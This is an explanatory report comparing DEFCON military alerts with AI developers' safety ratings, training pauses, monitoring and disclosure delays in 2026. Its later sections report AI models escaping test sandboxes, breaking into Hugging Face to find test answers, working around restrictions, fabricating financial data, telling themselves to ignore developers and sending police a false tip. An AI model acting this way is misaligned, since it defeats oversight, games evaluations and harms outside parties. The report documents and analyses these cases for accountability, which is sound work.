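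Inside the White House, people learned about the preparations only as they needed to. Chiles describes pink cards that gave senior officials a time and place to board a helicopter out of Washington. On 27 October, Kennedy's press secretary, Pierre Salinger, received an envelope for his wife containing instructions for leaving the city. She was to open it only if she learned he had gone into hiding.

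The Korean alert of August 1976 was more open, at least to the North Koreans it was aimed at. North Korean soldiers had killed two American officers with axes when a work party came to trim a poplar tree in the border zone. US forces in Korea went from DEFCON 4 to DEFCON 3, and the Americans planned to return and cut the tree down. They wanted North Korean radar to show waves of approaching American warplanes at the moment the North Koreans learned of the operation. At least a dozen B-52s flew towards the border without bombs, while hundreds of trucks moved artillery and ammunition. The North Koreans stood and watched the tree come down, and one of their leaders later offered something close to an apology.

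The killings and the tree-cutting were less than 72 hours apart, and Chiles found that the crisis got little press attention outside Korea. Reporters elsewhere may not have been very interested, since not everyone had been discreet. A hotel clerk in New Orleans greeted one Air Force captain on holiday with the news that the FBI and his squadron commander were looking for him. Jerome Martin, an Air Force historian, calls 1976 a case in which the DEFCON change served both its purposes, improving readiness and sending a strong signal. The signal was easy to understand because the North Koreans knew what the Americans were angry about. The situation was still dangerous, and when Chiles asked one infantryman how close they had come to an exchange of bombs and missiles, he told Chiles to hold his finger and thumb just short of touching.

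On 11 September 2001, officials meant the alert for the military's own bases, which they wanted to secure quickly. According to Blair, leaders can cancel a worldwide DEFCON change but cannot adjust it, so officials could not order extra guards without also putting bomber and missile bases on short notice. That was an odd signal to send other nuclear powers that day, though anyone who heard about the alert could guess the reason from the television news.

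| Alert | Level | Intended audience | Who found out, and how soon | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1960 | DEFCON 3, worldwide | US commanders | Newspapers abroad, within 15 hours | Hours |
| October 1962 | DEFCON 2 for SAC, 3 for most others | US forces, perhaps Moscow | Crisis already public; unclear when the public learned the level | About three weeks at DEFCON 2 |
| October 1969 | No DEFCON change | Moscow | US public decades later; Moscow uncertain | About two weeks |
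| October 1973 | DEFCON 3, worldwide | US forces and Moscow | Moscow at once; US public by morning | About two days, longer for the fleet |
| August 1976 | DEFCON 3 in Korea | North Korea | North Korea, as planned; few people outside Korea | Main crisis under three days |
| September 2001 | DEFCON 3, worldwide | US bases | Attacks already public; unclear when the public learned the level | Unclear |

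### How far the pattern can be trusted

A large alert is hard to hide partly because so many people know about it. If two million people know, and each has a one in 100,000 chance of telling a reporter on the first night, there will be 20 leaks on average. If they act independently, the chance of no leaks is about e⁻²⁰, or two in a billion. If only a thousand people know, and each is just as likely to talk, the chance of no leaks that night is 99%. The one in 100,000 figure is invented, but almost any plausible figure gives the same contrast. The risk of a leak depends on how many people know they are on alert, which is why the 1969 operation could be large and still stay quiet.

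The leaks seem to have done little military damage. Moscow knew about the 1973 alert without relying on American radio reports, and the 1960 leak mainly made civilians nervous and raised some awkward questions for Gates. The political damage was greater, because officials had planned for the alerts to stay secret and so had no convincing explanation ready when the news broke. The 1969 planners did prepare an explanation, but it was misleading.

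Six alerts are a small sample, and a biased one, because an alert that stayed completely secret cannot be on the list. If ten of a hundred alerts leaked at the time, and historians later learned of all ten but only nine of the other ninety, more than half of the nineteen alerts they knew about would have leaked. They would conclude that alerts usually leak, even though nine out of ten did not.

The records give some reason to worry about this. The National Security Archive found that the United States put forces on alert "almost routinely" from the late 1940s to the 1970s, and many of the documents it relied on became public only in 2021. A search for DEFCON changes alone would miss the 1969 alert. The bias is probably small for worldwide DEFCON changes, because many veterans would remember them. It could be large for cases in which a single command raised its level for a few days and no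 one outside asked why.

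## What would an AI developer's safety-alert level consist of?

No frontier AI developer appears to publish a single safety-alert level for the whole company. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each published a safety framework that sets out which model abilities they consider dangerous and what they will do when those abilities appear, but none of the three defines a company-wide level. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that most set thresholds for what a model can do. A company could have an unpublished internal level, but a developer without one would have to create it before disclosing it.

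The developer would also have to decide what the level describes. It could be the hazard rating of a particular model, the company's operating status (whether work is running normally, under restrictions or not at all), or the severity of an incident under way. In August 2026, OpenAI had something to report on all three. It thought that Astra, an unreleased model, might be "Critical" for cybersecurity, it had paused some training, and it was dealing with the aftermath of an incident in which OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), Astra had no part in the break-in, so the rating and the incident concerned different models.

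### Rating a model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two hazard ratings, High and Critical, in each of three areas. A model is rated High if it significantly increases an existing risk of "severe harm", and Critical if it creates a new kind of risk of such harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.

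| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps someone with basic technical training create a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important security flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or carries out new kinds of attack from a one-line goal |
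| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by delivering a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

A rating depends partly on how a company handles doubt, so two companies with the same evidence could honestly publish different ratings. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet Californian and European rules, explains that some tests can help rule out that a model has crossed a threshold but cannot prove that it has. When OpenAI could not rule this out, it has sometimes treated the model as if it had crossed the threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic had a similar doubt but determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic (2026) admitted that this was getting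 harder to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. The company still published a report on the model's sabotage risks.

OpenAI alone has two scales. Its governance framework sorts models into Tiers 1 to 3, and for cyberattacks Tiers 2 and 3 closely follow the wording of High and Critical. But the framework counts harm as severe if a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, a much lower threshold than the other scale uses. Anyone using both scales has to translate between them, as NORAD once did between its own readiness levels and those of the Joint Chiefs.

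The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has four thresholds. Two are for help with chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for new ones. Another is for AI systems that could plausibly carry out catastrophic sabotage, and the last is for automated research.

The automated research threshold shows how much can depend on wording. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies effective computing power (more hardware and better algorithms combined) by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by 9 × 9 = 81. Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July. The July version specifies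 that steady progress does not count, even if it would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. On a looser reading, that progress would have counted, so a company that published its level would also need to publish changes to the definitions.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "critical capability levels", at which a model without precautions could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. They cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. In April 2026 Google added lower "tracked" levels in some areas for harm that is significant but not severe.

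Google also sets an "alert threshold" for each critical level, to warn that a model may be about to reach it. Google does not test models continuously, so a model could otherwise cross a critical level between one full assessment and the next. Suppose the critical level corresponded to a score of 80% on some test, and models typically gained 15 points between assessments. The alert would then have to go off at 65% or lower. (These numbers are invented. The framework does not give the real scores.)

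Gemini 2.5 Pro is an early published example of a model setting off one of these alerts. In the 2025 model card, which describes the model and its test results, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for cyber abilities but had not reached the critical level. Google thought a revised version might reach that level within months, and it sped up its work on precautions.

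Google published the detailed results for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 in a separate safety framework report alongside the model card. Under the current framework, Google does a full assessment before a new model's first outside release. It repeats the assessment for later versions only if they are meaningfully more capable and the increase could undermine the earlier case that the risk was acceptable. Each report describes how one model did at one time, and readers may not learn of an alert that goes off between releases.

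An alert does not always lead to stronger precautions, either. Google first checks how close the model is to the critical level. If the model still seems far away and the risk acceptable, Google may update the alert threshold. That is reasonable when a test is too easy. But the scores are not public, so an outsider who reads that a new model did not set off an alert cannot tell whether the model is weaker than the last one or Google has moved the threshold.

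### Who decides, and what follows

All three companies publish their scales, and all three make the final decision themselves.

| Developer | Who decides | What crossing a threshold triggers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends, company leadership decides, and a board committee oversees | High: security controls during development and safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development as well, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them |
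| Anthropic | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | The protections planned for that threshold. Crossing the automated research threshold can also require an outside review or a delay |
| Google | An "appropriate governance function", which the framework does not name | Alert threshold: a closer look and a response plan. Critical level: a decision on whether security is adequate, and a written safety case before outside release |

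If Anthropic's chief executive and scaling officer want to go ahead largely because other companies' models already pose similar risks, they need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board.

Competitors also affect the precautions. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it would first acknowledge the change publicly. Google considers whether similar models with weak protections are already available. Anthropic lists safety measures that it thinks the whole industry should take, but says it cannot commit to following them alone. These positions are defensible because one company's restraint achieves less if a rival releases an equally dangerous model soon after. But they mean a "High"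 model next year could have weaker protections than a "High" model today, so outsiders would need to see the precautions as well as the rating.

### Operating status and incidents

An AI developer sometimes has to stop a training run within the hour. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI now does this. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text a model produces at each step, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that are slower and use more compute.

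If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI aims to issue this alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system picking up the problem, and it expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A suspicious run could therefore continue for about an hour even if everyone met the targets. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a central system that can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

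Of the three companies' published procedures, this is the closest to DEFCON, because people follow an instruction attached to the alert before they are sure what is wrong. However, it applies to one activity at a time, so OpenAI may pause one experiment while others continue. OpenAI has no public scale that combines these decisions into a company-wide status.

Outsiders cannot work out that status from the ratings. The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. When OpenAI could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, it paused the Astra work that did not meet its new security controls and let some of the rest continue. That complied with the framework if the new controls were adequate for a Critical model, or if being unable to rule out a Critical rating does not count as reaching it. Someone who knew only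 the rule and the rating might have expected all work on Astra to stop.

OpenAI plans to rewrite the framework to cover monitoring, alignment and security throughout training as well as at release, Constantin (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. At the end of September, OpenAI was still working on a framework for one part of this, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Developers would have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. This rule would tie operating status to evidence about the training run as well as to the model's hazard rating.

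Incident severity is the hardest of the three for outsiders to see. OpenAI has an internal response plan for judging an incident's severity and deciding which teams to notify, but its public description of the plan does not list the severity grades. In September 2026 it also announced three tracks for disclosing cases in which its models misbehave (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, Axios). The tracks are based on how much investigation a case needs rather than how severe it is, so a minor case that involves another company could be disclosed later than a serious one with clear facts.

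### Comparing these with DEFCON

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, used "AI Safety Level" both as a hazard rating for classes of models and as a kind of readiness level, like DEFCON, for the safeguards around them. Since October 2024 the term has referred only to the safeguards. Anthropic still uses it for its current protections, but no longer lists the controls that future levels would require, because it found such lists too rigid.

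OpenAI's model ratings and its readiness changed independently in the summer of 2026. Immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, although it had not yet rated any model above High. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was Critical, the highest rating on the company's scale, and described stronger safeguards for the model's planned release. Taking "Critical" to mean that an emergency was under way would be the same mistake as reading DEFCON as a measure of danger.

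A company could combine its hazard ratings into a single level by publishing the highest one, but that level would hardly ever go down. Models tend to become more capable, and a developer still knows how to build its earlier ones. After its first Critical model, the company would probably stay at Critical permanently, whether the month was quiet or it was dealing with a break-in. DEFCON can return to normal because it describes what the forces are doing, and a status that described the company's operations could too.

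Anthropic's risk reports contain the closest existing thing to one overall safety judgement. Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months, with some redactions, and each assesses the overall risk that remains after the company's precautions. A report covers all of Anthropic's publicly released models, along with any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those in earlier reports. The information can be up to 30 days old when published. If Anthropic decides between reports that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of those kinds, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. This reporting is far more informative than a number, but much too slow to show whether anything is wrong today.

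AI companies sometimes declare company-wide alerts, but the well-known ones were meant to make a company compete harder, not to address safety. In December 2022 The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" over the threat from ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released a few weeks earlier. Three years later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a code red in a memo that soon leaked. He told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and put off other projects, including advertising. In form, these alerts were more like DEFCON than any hazard rating is, because management used them to tell many people to change what they were working on.

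A developer could publish a short status report rather than a single number, with separate entries for its models, operations and incidents. OpenAI's report for mid-August 2026 might have listed Astra as possibly Critical, some work as paused, the largest planned training run as on hold, and one serious incident as under investigation.

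## What have AI developers told the public about their alerts, and how soon?

OpenAI made all of this public over four weeks in 2026. On 21 July it described the break-in, on 7 August the possible Critical rating, and on 18 August the halts in training. It disclosed the possible rating within a day but took weeks to disclose the main training pause, which had ended by then.

A delay like this can be hard to measure because, although the publication date is easy to find, it can be surprisingly difficult to decide when a company "knew" something.

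### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, in a closed environment with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The models got out onto the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, before anyone had connected it with OpenAI.

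An OpenAI security alert flagged unusual activity on 19 July, and staff linked it to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI (2026) published its first account on 21 July, one day after staff made the link.

The first public statement about the Hugging Face incident came on 21 July, eight weeks after the first warning signs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August with a technical report, describes several earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet when it should not have. On 27 June, 24 days before the public statement, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a hacking test, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, 16 days before the statement, another alert led responders to a serious compromise of an internal server.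 They repaired the damage, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

This looks more like a failure to pass information upwards than a decision to hide it. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp what the message board meant, and admits that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. A disclosure rule would not have helped, because a company cannot publish an alert that its own leaders haven't recognised. A fixed internal scale might have helped if it had required the on-call staff in June to decide whether agents probing the company's own network still counted as normal.

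The first account also left a lot out. OpenAI mentioned GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it had already released, and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later it said that the second model was a research prototype it had never meant to release, and that the agents had used exposed logins for four accounts on four other services. Staff described the message board at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. The warnings from May and June came out only on 26 August, three months after the internal team first noticed something.

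OpenAI explained the gaps by saying it was still investigating, which is a reasonable excuse for the first few days. It was still finding affected accounts a week later, and it published its early findings partly so that other companies could defend themselves. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more details, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions about the incident the day before. But people filled the gaps in the meantime. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026), published in Fortune on 18 August, described the message board as unknown to OpenAI's employees. Eight days later, OpenAI reported that one of its teams had seen it in May.

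### One day for a rating, weeks for a pause

On the night of 6 August, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra. It published this conclusion the next day, after giving the story to the news site Axios. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plans to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*).

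OpenAI said it spoke publicly because it thought it important to be transparent with the public, and with people who work on safety and security, about a "potential shift in capabilities". It cited a precedent from June 2025, when it described its preparations before its models reached the High threshold for biology, which they were then approaching. The statement listed the new precautions, including the partial pause on Astra work, but gave no test scores or estimate of how likely the Critical rating was.

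The same reasons applied to a training pause that OpenAI did not mention that day. After the break-in, it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It disclosed this on 18 August without giving exact dates. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, puts the start in late July. If the pause began between 21 and 31 July, OpenAI disclosed it 18 to 28 days after it started and 4 to 14 days after it ended. On those dates, the pause was either still in force on 7 August or had ended within the previous three days.

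OpenAI had earlier hinted that some training had stopped. In its first statement on the break-in, it wrote that it was imposing strict controls "at the cost of research velocity". At Black Hat, Michael Dalton of its technical staff described the company as "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". A careful reader might have guessed as much, but either phrase could equally have meant a few extra approval steps.

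OpenAI didn't explain why it took longer to announce the pause than the rating. Part of the reason may be that a company decides on a rating at a definite moment, using a published scale, while the pause was less clear-cut because staff had shut down many separate jobs and were restarting them one at a time. The timing also suited the company, because by 18 August it could announce the pause together with the new safeguards, rather than announce that training had stopped and nobody knew when it would restart.

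OpenAI had already disclosed a pause before this one, though Forlini described this one as the first. On 20 July the company reported pausing a single unreleased model that had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

OpenAI was more open about its largest planned training run. It announced on 18 August that the run was on hold and said that, before going ahead, it wanted to check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment from smaller runs. This is about as close as any of the companies came that summer to publishing a current operating status. The run restarted on 28 August, and the public learned of it four days later, on 1 September.

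That day OpenAI also confirmed that Astra was Critical, the worst rating on the scale, and in the same statement judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. OpenAI did not say when it made its final decision on the rating. On 18 August it was still writing that Astra "may" be Critical, so it probably announced the rating within two weeks of deciding.

### A wiki, a policy and a second pause

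In September, outsiders began to determine when disclosures happened. On Friday 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding roughly 17,000 posts by AI agents on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that the agents were its own and that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, Reuters reported that the company's leaders had known for weeks.

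The wiki was nearly abandoned and, as far as the reports show, nobody had stolen anything from it, so a company that reports only break-ins and injuries would not have reported this case. The case is still worth knowing about, because agents that were supposed to be doing something else had written thousands of messages on a stranger's website.

OpenAI published its three-track disclosure policy on 16 September. Any employee can flag a case. OpenAI aims to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations, which generally involve other companies, have no fixed target, but OpenAI may publish an initial notice before one is finished. Legal and security obligations can delay the details. An employee who wants a case published and is overruled can appeal to senior leadership.

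Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company was doing this voluntarily because the industry had no explicit disclosure standards. Fortune (2026) reported on 7 September that some safety researchers had doubts about a voluntary scheme before they had seen it.

With the policy, OpenAI released reports on six older incidents. In one, a model left instructions in its own notes to ignore messages from developers. In another, a model searched the web for other people's access keys, failed to get the financial data it was looking for and made up the figures. The oldest incident happened in October 2025, about eleven months before OpenAI released the report on it. In that case, a model uploaded material to a public file-sharing service without asking the user.

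But OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes all six as behaviour the company had observed in the previous six months. Both dates can be right if OpenAI found the October upload only when it later searched its records. In that case, much of the delay came before anyone at the company knew about it. A six-day target doesn't shorten that part of the delay if the six days are counted from when staff take up the case.

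The policy got its first serious test four days later, on Sunday 20 September. An agent in training was supposed to search an offline copy of the web, but it reached a public chatbot on the live internet. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It published a report on Friday 25 September, the fifth business day counting from the Monday and just inside the target for a simple case.

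The public learned of this pause while it was happening. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, dates the end of the pause to 1 October, so people knew about it for the last six of its eleven days. OpenAI also explained that it had wrongly assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. According to the passage quoted in Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), work would resume once the company had "both validated that the gap is resolved" and tested the system further. Giving a condition was sensible because nobody could honestly have given a date.

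This was much better than August, though the report may not have covered everything. Earlier that week, Transluce, an independent AI research firm, had said that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. Kahn wrote that OpenAI had not replied to questions about it. The incident also showed why an event's date matters. Until then, every case OpenAI had reported came from before its new security measures. This one came a month after them, so readers could tell the measures had not been enough.

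### Anthropic, Google and Meta

In its most prominent statement that summer, a 186-page report published on 14 August, Anthropic argued that a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary if it followed the safeguards described there. Four days later OpenAI announced its pause, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* contrasted the two companies.

A company's statement that all is well is useful only if the company would also tell the public when something was wrong. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models' abilities outran its ability to control them, but it withdrew that promise in February 2026. It argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer stopped while less careful ones carried on. So readers of the August report could not take continued training as a sign that Anthropic's controls had kept up with its models. They had to judge Anthropic's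 argument that the risk was low. METR reviewed that argument in October and agreed with the conclusion, but had serious reservations about the evidence.

Anthropic also had incidents to report. Its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests that summer, after someone accidentally gave them internet access. Axios noted that this was not technically an escape. That distinction matters to an engineer fixing the problem, but probably less to the organisations whose systems were accessed.

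A longer delay came to light on 9 October, when Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July one of the smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site's operators marked it as spam. Police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The wider public learned of the tip 70 to 100 days after it was sent, depending on the date in July.

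Anthropic called the overall impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The public learned of this change in operating status from the same report that disclosed the incidents that caused it.

Google reports its alerts alongside its models, so how long the public waits depends on the release schedule, and an alert about a model that Google never releases might never be made public. Meta also disclosed in early August that one of its models in development had hacked an outside system after an independent testing company set up a test wrongly, according to a news report carried by Rep. Lieu's office, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

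### How people read the news

On 18 August OpenAI said that Astra "may" meet the Critical cybersecurity threshold, but several outlets reported that it did. Forlini wrote that day that OpenAI had determined that Astra presented a "Critical" risk, and later referred to "the fact that Astra met the critical cybersecurity threshold". eWeek also presented the rating as definite in its headline, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, and referred to several models instead of one.

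Axios quoted the phrase "cannot rule out" on 7 August, and The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* also kept the doubt, so careful reporting was possible. But OpenAI's wording was easy to misread. It wrote that it had "determined" that Astra "may" have critical abilities, and a hurried reader will remember "determined". "Cannot rule out" is also compatible with almost any probability, whether 5% or 95%, and OpenAI didn't give one.

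These outlets reported Astra's rating prematurely, and OpenAI confirmed it two weeks later. The error still mattered in August, because OpenAI's halt rule clearly covers a Critical model but does not clearly cover one that only might be Critical. Forlini told readers that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing at that threshold, which implied that the company was just following its own rule. Based on the facts OpenAI had stated, however, the pause was at its discretion, which has different implications for how it might behave next time.

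Axios made a different mistake that week, similar to the common confusion over DEFCON. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written on X that the company had always said it would act if abilities were outstripping safety work. Axios took this to mean that Astra was showing signs of misalignment. But the possible Critical rating concerned Astra's abilities, and a model can be very good at hacking without tending to hack people unasked. In September OpenAI reported on a test of whether models would attack the systems around them when they could not solve a task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did.

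Axios had some grounds for worry, since Altman had also told a newsletter that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning revealed much less about possible misbehaviour than its predecessor's had, which makes a clean result for Astra somewhat harder to check. The problem is that one alarming word was used for two quite different worries.

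Some people wondered whether the companies' warnings were advertising. A headline about Anthropic's report that Claude had hacked three companies, linked from Constellation Research's *OpenAI*, included the question "Real worry or marketing?" The question is fair, because a warning that a model is dangerously good at hacking also promotes its abilities to customers. OpenAI gave its Astra warning to a news site as an exclusive, and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

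The marketing theory explains some disclosures much better than others. It fits the 7 August statement reasonably well but fits the pauses badly, because they delayed the product that the warning was supposed to advertise, and OpenAI said the new safeguards came at great cost. It is even harder to see what OpenAI gained commercially from telling people that a model had invented financial data. Publicity may well have affected how the companies presented their warnings without being the reason for them.

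People also interpreted the pause in opposite ways. An Axios headline used the phrase "blinks first", which implies that pausing meant losing a contest. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the pause a positive sign and a possible guide for how to handle safety concerns. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, considered it a legitimate effort and argued that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without it. If pausing comes to be seen as losing, companies will have a reason to keep their next pause quiet.

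### Who chooses the moment

| What happened | When the company knew | When the public heard | Gap | Left out at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | First signs in late May; link made 20 July | 21 July | 1 day from the link, 8 weeks from the first signs | Earlier warnings, the message board, accounts on other services |
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | Late July | 18 August | 18 to 28 days | Exact dates |
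| Astra may be Critical | Night of 6 August | 7 August | 1 day | Test scores, the wider training pause |
| OpenAI restarts its largest run | 28 August | 1 September | 4 days | Details of smaller runs still on hold |
| OpenAI agents fill a wiki with posts | Weeks earlier, reportedly | 4 September, from outsiders | Weeks | Everything, until outsiders published |
| Six older OpenAI incidents | Within the previous six months | 16 September | Up to 11 months from the event | Not clear |
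| OpenAI agent reaches the internet; second pause | 20 September | 25 September | 5 days | When the pause would end |
| Claude sends police a false tip | After a delay; it happened in July | 9 October | 70 to 100 days from the event | Not clear |

OpenAI was quickest to disclose the item that reflected best on it, a rating that showed its new model was powerful and the company was careful. The slowest disclosures were of mistakes. This pattern is what one would expect if companies timed disclosures to suit themselves, but it doesn't prove that they did. Mistakes take longer to notice and investigate than test results do, and they often involve another company that has to repair its systems before anyone publishes the details.

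The two OpenAI pauses make a better comparison because they are the same kind of event at the same company. The public waited at least 18 days to hear about the July pause and five days to hear about the September one. Between the two, OpenAI adopted a disclosure policy with deadlines, which may explain the shorter wait. But the company had also just been embarrassed by the wiki, and might have disclosed faster even without the policy. Nothing outside the company required it to treat the escape as a simple case with a six-day target.

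As with the DEFCON alerts, the table leaves out any alert that stayed secret, and nobody outside the companies can count those. The delays in the table are probably shorter than the usual delay, because the slowest disclosures haven't happened yet. If half of all alerts became public after 5 days and the other half after 100, someone who looked only at alerts from the past month would see just the fast ones and conclude that companies take 5 days. Similarly, a lack of reported alerts for November 2026 in early December could mean that little went wrong, or that the reports won't come out until February.

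Outside testers offer a partial check because they don't rely on a company to decide what is worth mentioning. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during its own hacking tests. Most came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute could count these actions because it ran the tests, but it could not observe what happened on the companies' own computers in the same way.

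## Who outside the company must already be told?

As of December 2026, no law in California, New York or the European Union clearly requires a developer to tell anyone promptly that it has raised an internal alert level or paused training, if no reportable incident has occurred. Legislators wrote the reporting duties mainly for cases where something has gone badly wrong or a company is releasing a model, and a pause can easily involve neither. California comes closest to covering a pause, with a confidential summary that large developers send to state officials every three months.

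### The incident laws

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Its heavier duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

The term covers theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and loss of control of a model, but only if either causes death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophe, which the law describes as a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This is the only incident that counts without actual harm, but the deception must show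 a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happen outside a test designed to bring it out.

A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If lives are in imminent danger, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The public does not see these reports, because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law. The legislature reasoned that publication could "threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident".

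New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in its final version on 27 March 2026, becomes binding on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Its list of incidents is very close to California's, according to an encyclopedia article, *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The deadline is much shorter, at 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the company was using the model internally, according to IRMI, an insurance training organisation. California requires the same four items.

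The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The accompanying Code of Practice is voluntary, but a company that signs it can use it to show that it complies with the Act. The Code's safety and security chapter sets specific deadlines, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to people, property or the environment.

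| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Binding, in force | Binding from 1 January 2027 | Act binding and in force; Code voluntary |
| Trigger | Death, injury or catastrophe, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows greater catastrophic risk | Nearly the same as California's | Serious harm to people, property or infrastructure, or a serious cybersecurity breach |
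| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office |
| What the public sees | Safety frameworks, reports on new models, and yearly anonymised incident figures from 2027 | Annual reports from the new office | Summaries of safety frameworks and model reports |
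| Protection for staff | Safety staff who go to certain authorities or managers | The state's general whistleblower law | The EU whistleblower directive |

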